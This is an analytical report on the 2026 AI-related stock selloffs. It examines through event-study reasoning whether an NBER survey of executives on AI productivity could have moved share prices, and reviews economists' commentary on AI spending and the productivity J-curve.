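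The argument works only if whoever takes the incumbents' business also pays the hyperscalers well. Competition could prevent that. Suppose ten companies offer AI tools equally good at comparing insurance prices. They may undercut one another until the tools cost almost nothing. Brokers would then lose their commissions while the data centres earned very little, so both fears would come true.

Ed Yardeni, an economist whom Pringle quotes, describes another way this could happen. AI can write new AI software, so each generation of products may quickly make the last one obsolete, and he sees AI hardware ageing rapidly too. Such fast progress would threaten established software firms and could leave hyperscalers with expensive equipment that went out of date before it paid for itself.

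Even if Wang is right that only one fear can come true, both groups of shares can fall together, because prices depend on the odds investors give each outcome. Suppose investors see an 80% chance that AI benefits nearly everyone, a 10% chance that it disappoints and a 10% chance that it replaces software firms. A hyperscaler share is worth $100, or $50 if AI disappoints, and a software share is worth $100, or $40 if AI replaces the firm. The expected values are $95 and $94. If investors change the odds to 60%, 20% and 20%, the values fall to $90 and $88.

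Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank told clients that the February selling within technology was a more realistic separation of winners from losers. He thought the falls in older industries were probably overdone. He expected large swings to continue because even by the end of 2026 there wouldn't be enough evidence to pick the winners confidently.

One fear can also worsen the other through the credit market. Software firms owe a lot of money to private lenders, and Bloomberg reported that more than $17.7 billion of US technology company loans had fallen to distressed prices within four weeks. In the note Choe reports, UBS strategists expected AI disruption to cause more defaults among weaker borrowers. Lenders might then charge everyone more, including the hyperscalers, which were borrowing heavily to build data centres. In a scenario the strategists thought less likely, this could cut capital spending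 and end the AI boom.

### Prices after mid-February

The selling picked up again at the end of the month, when a gloomy research memo pushed down the S&P 500. The memo was probably the Citrini report that InvestmentNews' *Why are investors (and many others) so scared of AI right now?* (2026) discusses. Still, Gulf Times reports that in early March the overall market was flat for the year. The companies that had fallen furthest didn't necessarily recover. When DW wrote about the big property services firms in March, their shares had barely moved since their mid-February drop.

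Later in the year the largest falls were in chipmakers, which had mostly avoided the February selloff. On Tuesday 23 June the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 3.3%, and the memory-chip maker Micron fell 13.2%. Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* gives several reasons, including a selloff in South Korea and investors' unease about the rise in chipmakers' shares, most of which had at least doubled in a year. Business customers were also starting to notice their AI bills. Uber had reportedly used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months.

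South Korea was again at the centre of the selling on 28 July, when the Kospi closed down nearly 11%. The Nasdaq 100 fell to 9.7% below its record. Roytburg (2026) describes three explanations in *'A lot of panic around the AI investment'*. CXMT, a Chinese memory-chip maker, had just listed its shares, which rose 466%. A Chinese firm had reportedly begun mass-producing chipmaking machines. Investors also feared that the hyperscalers were overspending.

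Analysts told Roytburg that the Chinese competition didn't justify the fall, since memory was scarce and its price was still rising. She found the fear about spending harder to dismiss. Alphabet's shares fell after it raised its planned 2026 capital spending to as much as $205 billion, even though it had just reported the largest quarterly profit in corporate history and an 82% rise in cloud revenue. In January, by contrast, strong revenue had lifted Meta's shares despite a bigger budget.

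The autumn fall was much larger than February's. The index compiler MSCI calculated that AI shares worldwide lost more than $6 trillion between 30 September and 6 November, according to International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026). That figure covers far more companies than the February totals for hyperscalers, so the ratio between them is a poor measure of how much worse the selling was. The S&P 500 gives a fairer comparison. It was still near its record on 12 February, but on 20 November it closed more than 10% below its 6 October record, a fall investors call a correction.

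The selling intensified after the US midterm elections. Almazora (2026), in *Markets plunge*, reported on 5 November that investors feared Democratic gains would slow the building of data centres. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia on 12 November, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, lists higher borrowing costs as another worry. Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 3.7% on 20 November, its seventh loss in a row. Nvidia lost 14%, and the Nasdaq composite fell 5.28%, erasing its gains for the year, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026).

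Some of these worries were almost the reverse of February's. In February investors sold Amazon because it planned to spend so much, but in November they sold chipmakers partly because data-centre building might slow down. Inquisitr also reports concern, as in February, about the cost of AI infrastructure and whether companies could earn enough from it. Spending less would reduce the hyperscalers' risk of wasting money but also mean fewer orders for their suppliers.

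The market recovered part of the loss within days. Shares in AI companies led a rebound on 30 November, leaving the S&P 500 down about 2.6% for the month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). But on 2 December investors were again moving money from technology into health care ahead of a likely rise in interest rates, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reported. On Friday 4 December the Nasdaq composite fell 2.3% and the S&P 500 fell 1.4% to 7,301.65, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026). The S&P 500 was then about 7% above its 12 February close.

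## Dates and price movements: whether the survey could have moved shares

Publication dates show when investors could first have acted on the survey, and prices in the following days give a rougher idea of whether they did.

### When the findings became public

The NBER dates the paper Monday 16 February 2026. US stock exchanges were closed that day for Presidents' Day, so Tuesday 17 February was the first day investors could trade US shares on the results. Many people heard about the survey only that afternoon, when Fortune published Rogelberg's *Thousands of CEOs just admitted AI had no impact on employment* (2026) at 1:32 pm New York time, about two and a half hours before the market closed. By Thursday the article was first on Fortune's list of most popular articles. Rogelberg discussed productivity and the return on companies' AI investment, but did not connect the survey with the fall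 in share prices.

The paper may have been public before the NBER posted it. Yotzov and colleagues also issued a version through the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, and its cover gives only "February 2026", with no day. An archived web page or the file's creation date could settle which version came first. But no known news report from before 16 February mentions the "no impact" result, and a paper that nobody had noticed is unlikely to have moved a trillion dollars of market value.

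The complete results can't have existed for long before then, because the UK panel's last round ran from 9 to 23 January, according to the Bank of England's *Monthly Decision Maker Panel data* (2026). In a talk the previous November, *Overview of the Decision Maker Panel*, Bunn (2025), one of the paper's authors, still listed international comparisons of AI's expected impact as future work. The NBER's date is about three weeks after the last UK answers, and investors had begun moving money out of technology long before then.

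The Bank of England published one of the survey's AI results before the paper came out. In the February edition of its *Monetary Policy Report*, the Bank wrote that UK firms expected AI to raise their productivity by around 0.6% a year over the next three years. This matches the paper's three-year forecast of 1.86% for the UK. The Bank's monthly release of 5 February covers prices, wages and employment, but not AI.

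Financial journalists picked up that figure before the paper came out. On 12 February the news service MNI published an interview with Jonathan Haskel, a former member of the Bank's interest-rate committee, who called an expected gain of 0.6 "really a lot" (Robinson, *AI Boom Doesn't Justify Lower Rates*). The early result was therefore hopeful, and gave investors a reason to buy shares in companies that sell AI, and perhaps to sell shares in companies AI might replace, but no reason to doubt that the hyperscalers' spending would pay off.

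The Atlanta Fed came much later. Yotzov and colleagues published their version there on 24 March, five weeks after the NBER's date.

| Date in 2026 | The survey | The market |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Last UK answers come in | Money has been leaving technology shares since October |
| 5 February | Bank of England's monthly release has no AI results | Software companies have lost about $1 trillion since 28 January |
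| 12 February | MNI discusses UK firms' hopeful forecast | S&P 500 falls 1.6% |
| 13 February | | Four hyperscalers are down by nearly $1.5 trillion |
| 16 February | NBER's date for the paper | US exchanges do not open |
| 17 February | Fortune's article appears at 1:32 pm | S&P 500 rises 0.1% |
| 19 February | Bloom gives a talk on AI and productivity | S&P 500 falls 0.3% |
| 24 March | Atlanta Fed version appears | |

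### Losses that came too early

All the losses that reporters had added up by 15 February came from trading on or before Friday 13 February. Unless investors had the results early, the survey could not have caused any of the $1 trillion loss that Asia Financial reportedly linked to it. Nor could it have caused the losses of software companies, the $2 trillion loss that JPMorgan estimated, the foreign selling in South Korea and Taiwan, or the falls in insurance, wealth management, property and trucking shares.

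A leak is possible in principle, because the paper has thirteen authors at eight institutions and economists often show drafts to colleagues. But for a leak to explain the selloff, the people with early access would have had to sell enough to move the share prices of some of the largest companies in the world. Reporters were asking traders every day why prices were falling, and none of their accounts mentions a survey of executives.

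The paper could still have affected prices from 17 February onwards, but over the first four trading days, from the close on 13 February to the close on 20 February, the S&P 500 rose 1.1% and the Nasdaq composite rose 1.5%. This doesn't rule out an effect, because prices might have risen further without the survey. Economists look for such an effect by comparing a share's price movement with how it would probably have moved without the survey.

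### How an event study works

The comparison is called an event study. It starts by choosing an event day, which should be the first day investors could trade on the news. For the survey, that is 17 February. Researchers often add a few days in case the news spreads slowly, which makes sense here because the Fortune article came out in the afternoon and people were still reading it on Thursday.

The researcher then estimates how the share normally moves with the market, using its daily returns over an earlier period, such as 120 trading days. A statistical fit to those returns gives b, how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and a, the share's average return on days when the market is flat. The earlier period should end before the selloff so that the turmoil isn't counted as normal.

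With these numbers, the abnormal return on any day is

AR = R − (a + bRm)

where R is the share's actual return and Rm is the market's. The part in brackets is the expected return.

The S&P 500 rose 0.10% on 17 February, so an invented hyperscaler with a = 0.02% and b = 1.2 would have an expected return of 0.02 + 1.2 × 0.10 = 0.14% that day. If its share fell 1%, its abnormal return would be −1.14%. If the share then rose 0.4% on Wednesday, fell 0.9% on Thursday and rose 0.5% on Friday, its abnormal returns, given the S&P 500's actual moves, would be −0.29%, −0.58% and −0.35%. The cumulative abnormal return over the four days would be −2.36%.

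For a company the size of Microsoft, worth about $2.98 trillion on 13 February, that would be a shortfall of $70 billion. Even a shortfall this large could have nothing to do with the event, because shares stray from their expected returns all the time. The last step is therefore to compare the result with this ordinary variation.

Suppose the invented share's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation, a measure of their typical size, of 1.5%. The abnormal return will lie within 1.96 × 1.5 = 2.9 percentage points of zero on about 95% of ordinary days. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days, so over four days it doubles and the range widens to 5.9 points either way. A total of −2.36% is well inside that range. Even without a survey, the share would do at least that badly in about one four-day period in five.

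By this standard, the survey would have had to lower Microsoft's market value by about $88 billion in a single day, or $175 billion over four days, for its effect to be detectable. To detect an effect of 0.5%, or about $15 billion, researchers would have to average about 35 separate surprises of that size, and this survey's findings have been released only once.

Averaging the four hyperscalers' abnormal returns reduces the noise somewhat. It would halve the noise if the returns were unrelated, but the companies tend to react to the same news. With a correlation of 0.4 between each pair, the standard deviation of the average is about 1.1%, and a one-day effect must exceed about 2.2% to stand out. These numbers are illustrative, and the actual threshold in February was probably higher because technology shares were swinging more than usual.

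Event studies work much better for sudden, large moves. When the former karaoke company announced its freight platform on 12 February, CH Robinson's shares fell 15% and the S&P 500 fell 1.6%. If the shares normally move one for one with the market, their abnormal return was −13.4%. Even with a standard deviation of 2%, that is a fall of nearly seven standard deviations. An event study can therefore show that something unusual happened to freight brokers that day, but it would probably miss a small reaction to the survey.

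### The first four trading days

Closing levels for the main indexes allow a rough version of the test. The table uses the Nasdaq composite to represent technology shares and the S&P 500 to represent the market. The calculation assumes that a is zero and b is 1.2 rather than estimating them from past returns.

| Date | S&P 500 return | Nasdaq return | Expected Nasdaq return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
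| 17 February | +0.10% | +0.14% | +0.12% | +0.02% |
| 18 February | +0.56% | +0.78% | +0.67% | +0.11% |
| 19 February | −0.28% | −0.31% | −0.34% | +0.03% |
| 20 February | +0.69% | +0.90% | +0.83% | +0.06% |
| Total | | | | +0.22% |

The total is slightly positive, so technology shares did a little better than expected. It is +0.43% with b = 1 and almost exactly zero with b = 1.4, and it would be negative only if b were higher still.

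This is weak evidence, however, because the same giant companies make up a large part of both indexes. If investors sold Microsoft and Nvidia, both indexes would fall and much of the effect would cancel out. On 12 February, a day of heavy selling over AI, the Nasdaq fell 2% and the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, yet the same formula gives an abnormal return of only −0.08%.

The Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, contains none of the hyperscalers and so avoids most of this problem. It gained 0.7% between the closes on 13 and 19 February, while the Nasdaq gained 0.6%. A gap that small could easily be chance. A proper test would compare the hyperscalers' own share prices with an index that excludes them, ideally minute by minute around the time of the Fortune article.

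Even with a proper test, a survey effect of a few tenths of a per cent would be hard to find among that week's other news and price swings. On Tuesday the S&P 500 rose by as much as 0.5% and fell by nearly 1% before closing almost unchanged, according to *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 2/17/2026* (2026) from the Washington news station WTOP. Nvidia was at different times among the biggest drags on the market and among its biggest supports. General Mills fell after warning that its customers were less confident, and Paramount Skydance rose on news about its bid for Warner Bros. Discovery.

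Wednesday was the first full trading day after Fortune's article. Reports on the US economy were stronger than economists had expected, which pushed up government bond yields, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 2/18/2026* (2026). Nvidia rose 1.6% after Meta announced a long-term partnership to use millions of its chips and other equipment, according to *Nvidia leads US markets higher* (2026) from the Australian bank CommBank.

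On Thursday, oil prices rose because investors feared a conflict between the US and Iran. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 2/19/2026* (2026) also reports that shares fell sharply in the owner of Booking.com, which investors thought might lose customers to AI competitors, and in private-credit companies, which lend to businesses that AI might harm. Neither the Tuesday nor the Thursday report mentions the survey.

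The biggest news came on Friday, when the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's sweeping tariffs. The tariffs had panicked markets when Trump announced them the year before, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Wall Street keeps calm after the Supreme Court strikes down Trump’s tariffs* (2026). Shares had wavered before the ruling, after figures showed slower growth and faster inflation. Trump then promised new tariffs by other means, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/20/2026* (2026).

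An event window that ends on Tuesday avoids most of this news but misses nearly everyone who read about the survey later in the week. Extending it to Friday includes those readers, but also a Supreme Court ruling and a multi-year chip deal.

### Which companies should have gained and lost

The direction in which different shares moved may be a clue to whether the survey affected them, even if the effect was too small to measure. News that AI has had little effect should hurt companies that sell AI equipment and computing power, and help those that investors expect AI to displace. If investors were reacting to the survey, shares in the first group should have fallen relative to those in the second.

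Microsoft belongs to both groups. Many other software firms sell their own AI features, so disappointing results among their customers could reduce their sales even as the fear of displacement eased. Nvidia fits more clearly in one group, and insurance brokers, property services firms and freight brokers fit more clearly in the other.

The share price moves that market reporters singled out after publication were the opposite of what the survey would be expected to cause. Nvidia led the market up on Wednesday, although the survey should have hurt it. The survey should have helped the owner of Booking.com and the private-credit lenders, but their shares fell on Thursday.

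Nvidia's rise shows at most that its deal with Meta mattered more to investors than the survey did. Thursday's falls are more informative because they came two days after a widely read article reported that AI had changed almost nothing at nine firms in ten. Investors were still selling shares in companies they feared would lose business to AI, so either they had not heard of the survey or it had not reassured them.

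Perhaps these investors paid more attention to the executives' forecasts, which could make disruption look closer. But those forecasts also suggested that customers would soon benefit from the AI they were buying, which would have been good news for the companies selling it. In that case, the survey would have eased the fear about spending and tended to raise the hyperscalers' shares, contrary to the link Asia Financial reported.

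Shares were already falling before the survey was published on 16 February. In the week before publication, CBRE fell 16%, Jones Lang LaSalle 15% and Cushman & Wakefield 20%, the largest drops in property services since the pandemic selloff of 2020, according to Philippine Star's *AI scare trade* (2026). The investment firms Blue Owl, TPG, Ares and KKR were each down more than 10% for the year. UBS had warned that the default rate on US private credit could reach 13% in an aggressive disruption scenario.

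Fear of new AI products drove this selling. Philippine Star links the fall in insurance brokers' shares to Insurify's tool and to an app from the Spanish insurer Tuio that OpenAI had approved for ChatGPT. The survey's finding that AI had so far made little difference would have been a reason to keep the shares. So even if the survey had leaked in early February, it would not explain this part of the selloff well.

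The hyperscalers' losses do move in the direction the survey would predict, since investors doubted that AI spending would pay off. A leak would matter most for these losses, but without one, the dates rule out the survey as a cause.

### The MIT report and the Citrini scenario

Research about AI can apparently move share prices. Reporters linked falls to two other documents much more directly than anyone has linked a fall to the NBER survey. Those two documents had opposite messages.

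In August 2025 an MIT report became known for the claim that 95% of organisations had got no return from generative AI. The Daily Upside's *Tech Stocks Slide as AI Struggles* describes the finding more mildly. Companies had spent $30 billion to $40 billion on the technology, and 5% of pilot programmes had led to "rapid revenue acceleration", while the vast majority had achieved less. A pilot that didn't increase revenue rapidly could still have been worth its cost.

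The Nasdaq fell on Tuesday 19 and Wednesday 20 August. The chipmakers Micron and Intel each lost less than 10%, and Palantir was about 20% below its recent high. The Daily Upside attributes part of the pullback to investors spooked by the MIT report. The timing is consistent with that explanation, and so is the fall in these shares, because the companies sell AI software or computer chips.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Palantir's 20% fall is measured from a recent high, so it may include losses from before investors had heard of the report. Investors may also have been reacting to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had just told The Verge that the AI market was a "bubble" full of "overexcited investors". His warning and the report of poor returns reached investors at nearly the same time, and both should hurt companies that sell AI, so neither the dates nor a comparison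 of sectors can separate their effects. It is reasonable to think that the MIT report contributed, but there is no good way to measure how much.

The MIT report also makes it less likely that investors reacted strongly to the NBER survey. By February 2026 they had known for six months that many companies were struggling to profit from AI. The survey was larger and more careful, but its main result was similar, so it was probably less surprising.

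The other document came out over the weekend, after the survey had been public for one trading week. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a scenario set in 2028 in which AI has replaced so many office workers that consumer spending and financial markets collapse. The scenario was imagined and contained no new measurements of AI's effects. It was probably the gloomy memo that Gulf Times blamed for the S&P 500's fall on the next trading day, Monday 23 February.

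The index rose on Tuesday but closed 0.3% below the previous Friday's level. On Wednesday it rose another 0.8%, which put it 0.5% above that level. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 2/25/2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia and other technology companies led Wednesday's gains, hours before Nvidia was due to publish its results. If investors had come to believe the scenario, prices should have stayed lower. Many may have sold on Monday and then changed their minds, though optimism about Nvidia could also have outweighed a lasting worry. The recovery of the whole index is also weak evidence of how the companies that had fallen most fared.

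Tariffs are another possible explanation for Monday's fall. Investors knew before the weekend that the Supreme Court had struck down the old tariffs and that Trump planned new ones. Unlike in August, comparing sectors could help distinguish between the explanations. New tariffs should mainly hurt importers and manufacturers, while Citrini's scenario should hurt software firms and companies that depend on office workers' jobs and spending.

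The timing links the fall in shares more clearly to the Citrini scenario than to the NBER survey. Both came out while the market was closed. Shares fell in the first session after the scenario, whereas the S&P 500 rose slightly in the first session after the survey.

The two February documents also had different implications for share prices. On 23 February, the survey's finding on employment was, if anything, a reason not to sell.

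## Commentary: how investors and economists set the findings against AI spending

Most of the economists and strategists who questioned AI spending in February 2026 were not talking about the survey. Some had published their views before it came out. Reporters then quoted them next to the survey's results, which made their separate opinions look like reactions to it.

In the Fortune article of 17 February, Rogelberg gave the survey's main figures and then quoted Torsten Slok of Apollo: "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data." Slok wrote this on 14 February, according to Fortune (2026), two days before the NBER's date for the paper. He doesn't mention the survey in his Apollo note, *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*. An Australian investment newsletter, Fat Tail Daily (2026), also discussed the survey and Slok's remark together on 21 February, saying that the survey echoed a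 famous remark about computers and that Slok was right.

Writers who cited the survey disagreed about what it meant. The trade site AI News said the small effects reflected "the early phases of deployment rather than a failure of the technology", since three years is a short time and firms were using AI only for particular tasks. Fat Tail Daily stressed that nearly 90% of firms had seen no effect.

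### Slok's warnings from February to October

Slok became the best-known proponent of the pessimistic view that companies have spent on AI much faster than their customers have benefited from it. He was optimistic earlier in the month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why you shouldn’t worry about AI eating the stock market*, reports that Slok predicted in a note of 8 February that software companies' problems would not spread, because the US economy was "about to take off". One of his reasons was that lenders and investors had already committed the money for many of the year's data centres.

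Six days later Slok was asking whether AI had produced any gains. The two notes are compatible, because building a data centre adds to economic output whether or not anyone profits from it afterwards. But he was not among those warning investors to sell in early February.

In his note of 14 February, Slok found no sign of AI in US employment, productivity or inflation. He also found none in the profit margins of the "S&P 493", the S&P 500 companies other than the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla). He wrote that the gains might or might not come later.

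According to the same note, competition between language model companies was also pushing the price of using their models towards zero, whereas in the 1980s a computer company with a new product could charge a lot until rivals caught up. If the price of AI falls by 90% and customers use five times as much, the sellers' revenue halves.

The warning that the press reported in July comes from a note dated 30 June, in which Slok (2026) argued that the value of AI companies depends entirely on the promise that margins in the rest of the S&P 500 will eventually rise. Software firms can put AI into their products almost at once, but hospitals, banks, utilities and manufacturers have to redesign their processes and satisfy regulators first. Slok warned that investors would face "a painful repricing" if the gains took five years instead of five months. Neither period is an estimate, and the accompanying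 chart uses invented values for illustration.

The June note uses margins as its evidence. *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that margins at the Magnificent Seven rose from around 15% to 25% between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, while those of the other companies stayed at about 10%. In August, Slok (2026) examined each of the other sectors in *The buyers of AI are still waiting for the payoff* and concluded that the boom was raising margins only at the companies selling AI.

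Some companies selling AI were also losing money. Slok put the operating margin of companies that make AI models and applications at −59%, according to Fortune (2026), which means they spent $1.59 for every dollar of revenue. Chipmakers and other suppliers to these companies are profitable, but in Slok's account the money comes from investors who keep funding the losses, not from customers.

By 24 October Slok was writing that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. He now thought large companies outside technology were cutting back and had begun to treat their spending on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill, as a cost to control. Start-ups funded by venture capital were still spending more. His evidence was revenue per worker, profit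 margins, a productivity measure from the San Francisco Fed and customer data from the payments company Ramp.

However, profit margins are a poor test of whether AI works. If every insurer uses AI to process claims more cheaply, competition may force them all to cut their prices, which would benefit policyholders but leave margins unchanged. Margins also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Slok notes that health-care margins have halved since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT came out.

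Gains as small as those in the survey would barely affect margins. If wages are a third of a firm's sales, a 0.29% rise in sales per employee lifts a 10% margin to about 10.1%. Even the 1.4% rise that executives forecast would lift it only to about 10.5%, before the cost of paying for any AI. Flat margins therefore can't show whether executives are right about the past three years, and may not show whether they are right about the next three. But investors who paid for a large, fast improvement have little reason to be reassured by gains too small to show up in margins.

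Slok's finding that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker was also flat outside the Magnificent Seven is harder to rebut. If competition had merely passed AI's benefits on to customers through lower prices, real revenue per worker should have risen.

Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, disagrees with Slok mainly about the future. Lichtenberg reports that Hatzius expects AI investment to "ultimately pay off in terms of higher productivity and economywide profits". Part of the payoff would come through lost jobs, which would hurt the economy at first. He also expected the boost to growth from the AI boom to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. An investor could agree that AI investment will eventually pay off and still sell, because that prediction has no date.

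The economist Servaas Storm is more pessimistic than Slok and doesn't expect a payoff large enough to justify the boom. His April working paper, *Russell’s Teapot* (Storm, 2026), lists four signs that the AI bubble has peaked: cash shortages at AI firms, a price war, trouble in private credit, and rising energy costs and interest rates. He thinks the boom would end even without these problems, because AI's overall effect on productivity will disappoint.

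### Solow's remark and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Companies had been buying computers for years, but according to Rogelberg, US productivity growth had slowed from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% after that. Economists call this the Solow paradox. Growth picked up between 1995 and 2005, and people who expect AI's benefits to arrive late usually cite that decade.

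In his San Francisco Fed talk on the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, Bloom gave the older example of factories that ran on steam. One engine turned a long central shaft, and belts carried its power to every machine, so owners built tall, narrow factories around the shaft. When electric motors arrived, owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The benefit came 20 or 30 years later, once they had built low, wide factories with a small motor at each machine.

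The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson developed a formal account of such delays with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Technologies with uses across the economy need a lot of other investment, such as training, new software and redesigned ways of working, before their benefits appear. Much of this investment is intangible, and national accounts measure it badly. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) shows how this first makes productivity growth look too low and later too high. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a letter J.

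A hypothetical firm has 100 employees and $20 million of sales, or $200,000 per employee. It moves five people from their normal work to redesigning the business around AI, and sales fall by 5% to $19 million, or $190,000 per employee. If the redesign is worth $1 million, the firm is producing as much as before, but its accounts record only what it sold.

Two years later the five people are back at their old jobs, and the new processes have lifted sales to $21.5 million. Sales per employee are now $215,000, up 13% from the low point but only 7.5% from the start. Some of this gain is a return on the firm's investment in the redesign, as it would be if the firm had bought a machine. Statisticians who did not count the redesign as an investment will attribute the whole gain to higher productivity.

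The effect can be large for a whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted total factor productivity (output relative to the combined labour and capital used to produce it) for intangible investment, mostly connected with software and computer hardware. The adjusted level at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in official statistics. The equivalent effect for AI was "small but growing" in 2018.

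This theory could explain why AI has done so little for productivity, but it doesn't fit the executives' answers neatly. Firms on the downward part of the curve should report that AI has reduced their sales per employee. Nine in ten reported no effect, and the average effect was slightly positive. Gains and losses may have cancelled out inside many firms. Alternatively, most firms, whose executives use AI for about an hour and a half a week, may not have begun the costly reorganisation. If so, they haven't reached the dip, and investors have longer to wait than the theory's supporters might suggest.

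Brynjolfsson thinks the wait for productivity gains from AI may already be over. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, published on 15 February, Ma (2026) reported Brynjolfsson's estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. Brynjolfsson saw this as the start of a "harvest phase", though he said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm it. Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard, quoted in Futurism, found no evidence that AI was behind the strong productivity figures and attributed them to the ordinary business cycle.

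The survey gives Perkins some support. Productivity growth in 2025 was 1.3 percentage points above its average, while US executives reported a total gain from AI of 0.24% over three years. Even if the whole 0.24% had come in 2025, it would explain less than a fifth of the increase. Either executives are missing most of AI's effect or something else caused most of the increase.

Syverson is more cautious than Brynjolfsson, his co-author. In an August essay, Syverson (2026) called AI "plausibly the newest general purpose technology" and left open whether it would speed up productivity growth as earlier ones had, and for how long.

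People can use the J-curve to explain away any disappointing result unless they say what would count against it, such as a lack of gains at firms that reorganised early and have had years to benefit. Bay Area Science carries the abstract of a study on AI in manufacturing. As the J-curve predicts, using AI reduced productivity and profits at first, especially in older businesses, but firms that adopted it before 2017 later grew faster. However, the later growth applies only to firms that survived, and those that AI harmed most may have closed. The study also concerns industrial AI, while most of the surveyed firms that generate text with AI could not have started doing so before late 2022.

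A second test is whether firms keep investing. If they are cutting back before seeing a gain, as Slok claimed in October, many will never reach the upward part of the curve. But his evidence is about token bills, which can also fall because tokens have become cheaper or because staff have learned which jobs need an expensive model.

The executives expect a 1.4% productivity gain from AI by about the end of 2028. If the same panels still report almost no gain by then, it will be much harder to argue that the benefits are merely late.

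Even if the J-curve is right, shareholders may not do well. The productivity revival of 1995 to 2005 included the dot-com crash, in which the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value. Computers raised productivity, but investors had paid too much for the companies selling the technology, and many of those companies failed. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) point out that market values include the intangible investments that statistics miss. Investors who believe in the J-curve may therefore have paid for the productivity gains years in advance, and they lose money if the gains come later than they assumed.

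### Too many winners

Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank thought investors had priced almost every technology company as a winner. His explanation of the selloff, which Pringle published at 6:55 am New York time on 16 February, didn't rely on the survey or any measurement of productivity.

A simple example illustrates his view. Suppose ten companies compete in a market with room for three winners, each worth $100 billion, and the losers are worth nothing. If investors give every company a 50% chance of winning, they value each at $50 billion and all ten at $500 billion. But the three winners can be worth only $300 billion in total. Once investors notice this, the group loses $200 billion in value, even though the technology works as well as they had thought.

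This would explain why prices fell so far without much bad news, and why investors sold shares in companies with good results, since one good quarter is weak evidence that a company will be among the three. Jeremy Siegel, an emeritus finance professor at Wharton, made a related point a week earlier. He wrote that when a company announces $200 billion of capital spending, investors should ask how long it will take to pay back and whether the company can keep competitors out.

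Reid's explanation fits almost any pattern of prices, which weakens it. It could account for technology shares falling together, because investors had realised that there were too many expected winners, or for some rising while others fell, because investors were telling the companies apart. It also does not explain why shares in trucking firms and property brokers fell, since few people had bought them as bets on AI.

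Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, estimated the odds of four outcomes, which Fortune (2026) reported on 3 March: a 40% chance that AI would bring a smooth expansion in 2026, 25% that it would fall flat and set off a market correction, 20% that it would disrupt jobs faster than the labour market could adjust, and 15% that it would produce a boom like that of the 1990s. AI has a large effect on the economy in three of the four outcomes, which have a combined probability of 75%. An investor who accepted these odds would already have allowed for a good chance of disappointment.

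### What fund managers thought

Bank of America's monthly poll of fund managers gives more direct evidence of what professional investors believed. In the February poll of 162 managers, who together managed $440 billion, a record 35% said companies were investing too much, according to Cyprus Mail's *Investors warn of overinvestment as market sentiment stays bullish* (2026).

Managers almost certainly answered the bank's February poll before the survey of executives was public. Axios reports that the bank released the results on Tuesday 17 February, within a few hours of Fortune's article. The bank's November poll ran from 7 to 13 November, and Fortune (2025) reported the results on the 18th. On the same timetable, managers would have finished answering the February poll by about the 12th, four days before the NBER's date for the paper.

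Their doubts had clearly begun months before the survey. In November, the share of managers who thought companies were investing too much exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by 20 percentage points. The first group had not been the larger one since August 2005. Bank of America attributed the change to the size of AI capital spending and the way companies were paying for it. Reports of the February poll give a simple percentage rather than a difference between two shares, so the two months' figures may not be strictly comparable.

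Axios describes the 35% as managers who thought companies were spending too much on AI. Other reports refer to companies' investment in general, which is probably closer to the question managers were asked. AI accounts for so much of the growth in investment that the difference may not matter much.

The same managers were otherwise the most bullish they had been since June 2021, according to Bloomberg's *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (2026), and their hopes for a global boom were the highest in four years. Yet they were reducing their holdings of technology shares. They seem to have been worried only about AI spending, since they were moving out of the companies that pay for data centres while remaining confident about the wider economy. If they had believed that AI was about to put large numbers of companies out of business, they would presumably have been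 gloomier.

Bank of America's strategists were less optimistic than the managers they polled. Fortune (2026) reported on 20 February that the bank thought the promised economic boom from AI might not arrive. The extra interest that hyperscalers paid on their bonds was the highest in three years, and the bank's US share strategists expected an "AI air pocket" later in 2026. AI shares fell heavily that autumn, though not only because of doubts about spending.

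### Bloom's account and the "Big Bet"

The phrase "The Big Bet on AI Productivity" probably came from the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier, who hosted the university's 19 February webinar, although the title slide has Bloom's name on it. The event page, Markus’ Academy's *Nick Bloom on The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), credits Brunnermeier with the introduction, and the first listed part of Bloom's talk starts almost nine minutes into the video. The slides also refer to earlier webinars in the series, as a host's introduction might.

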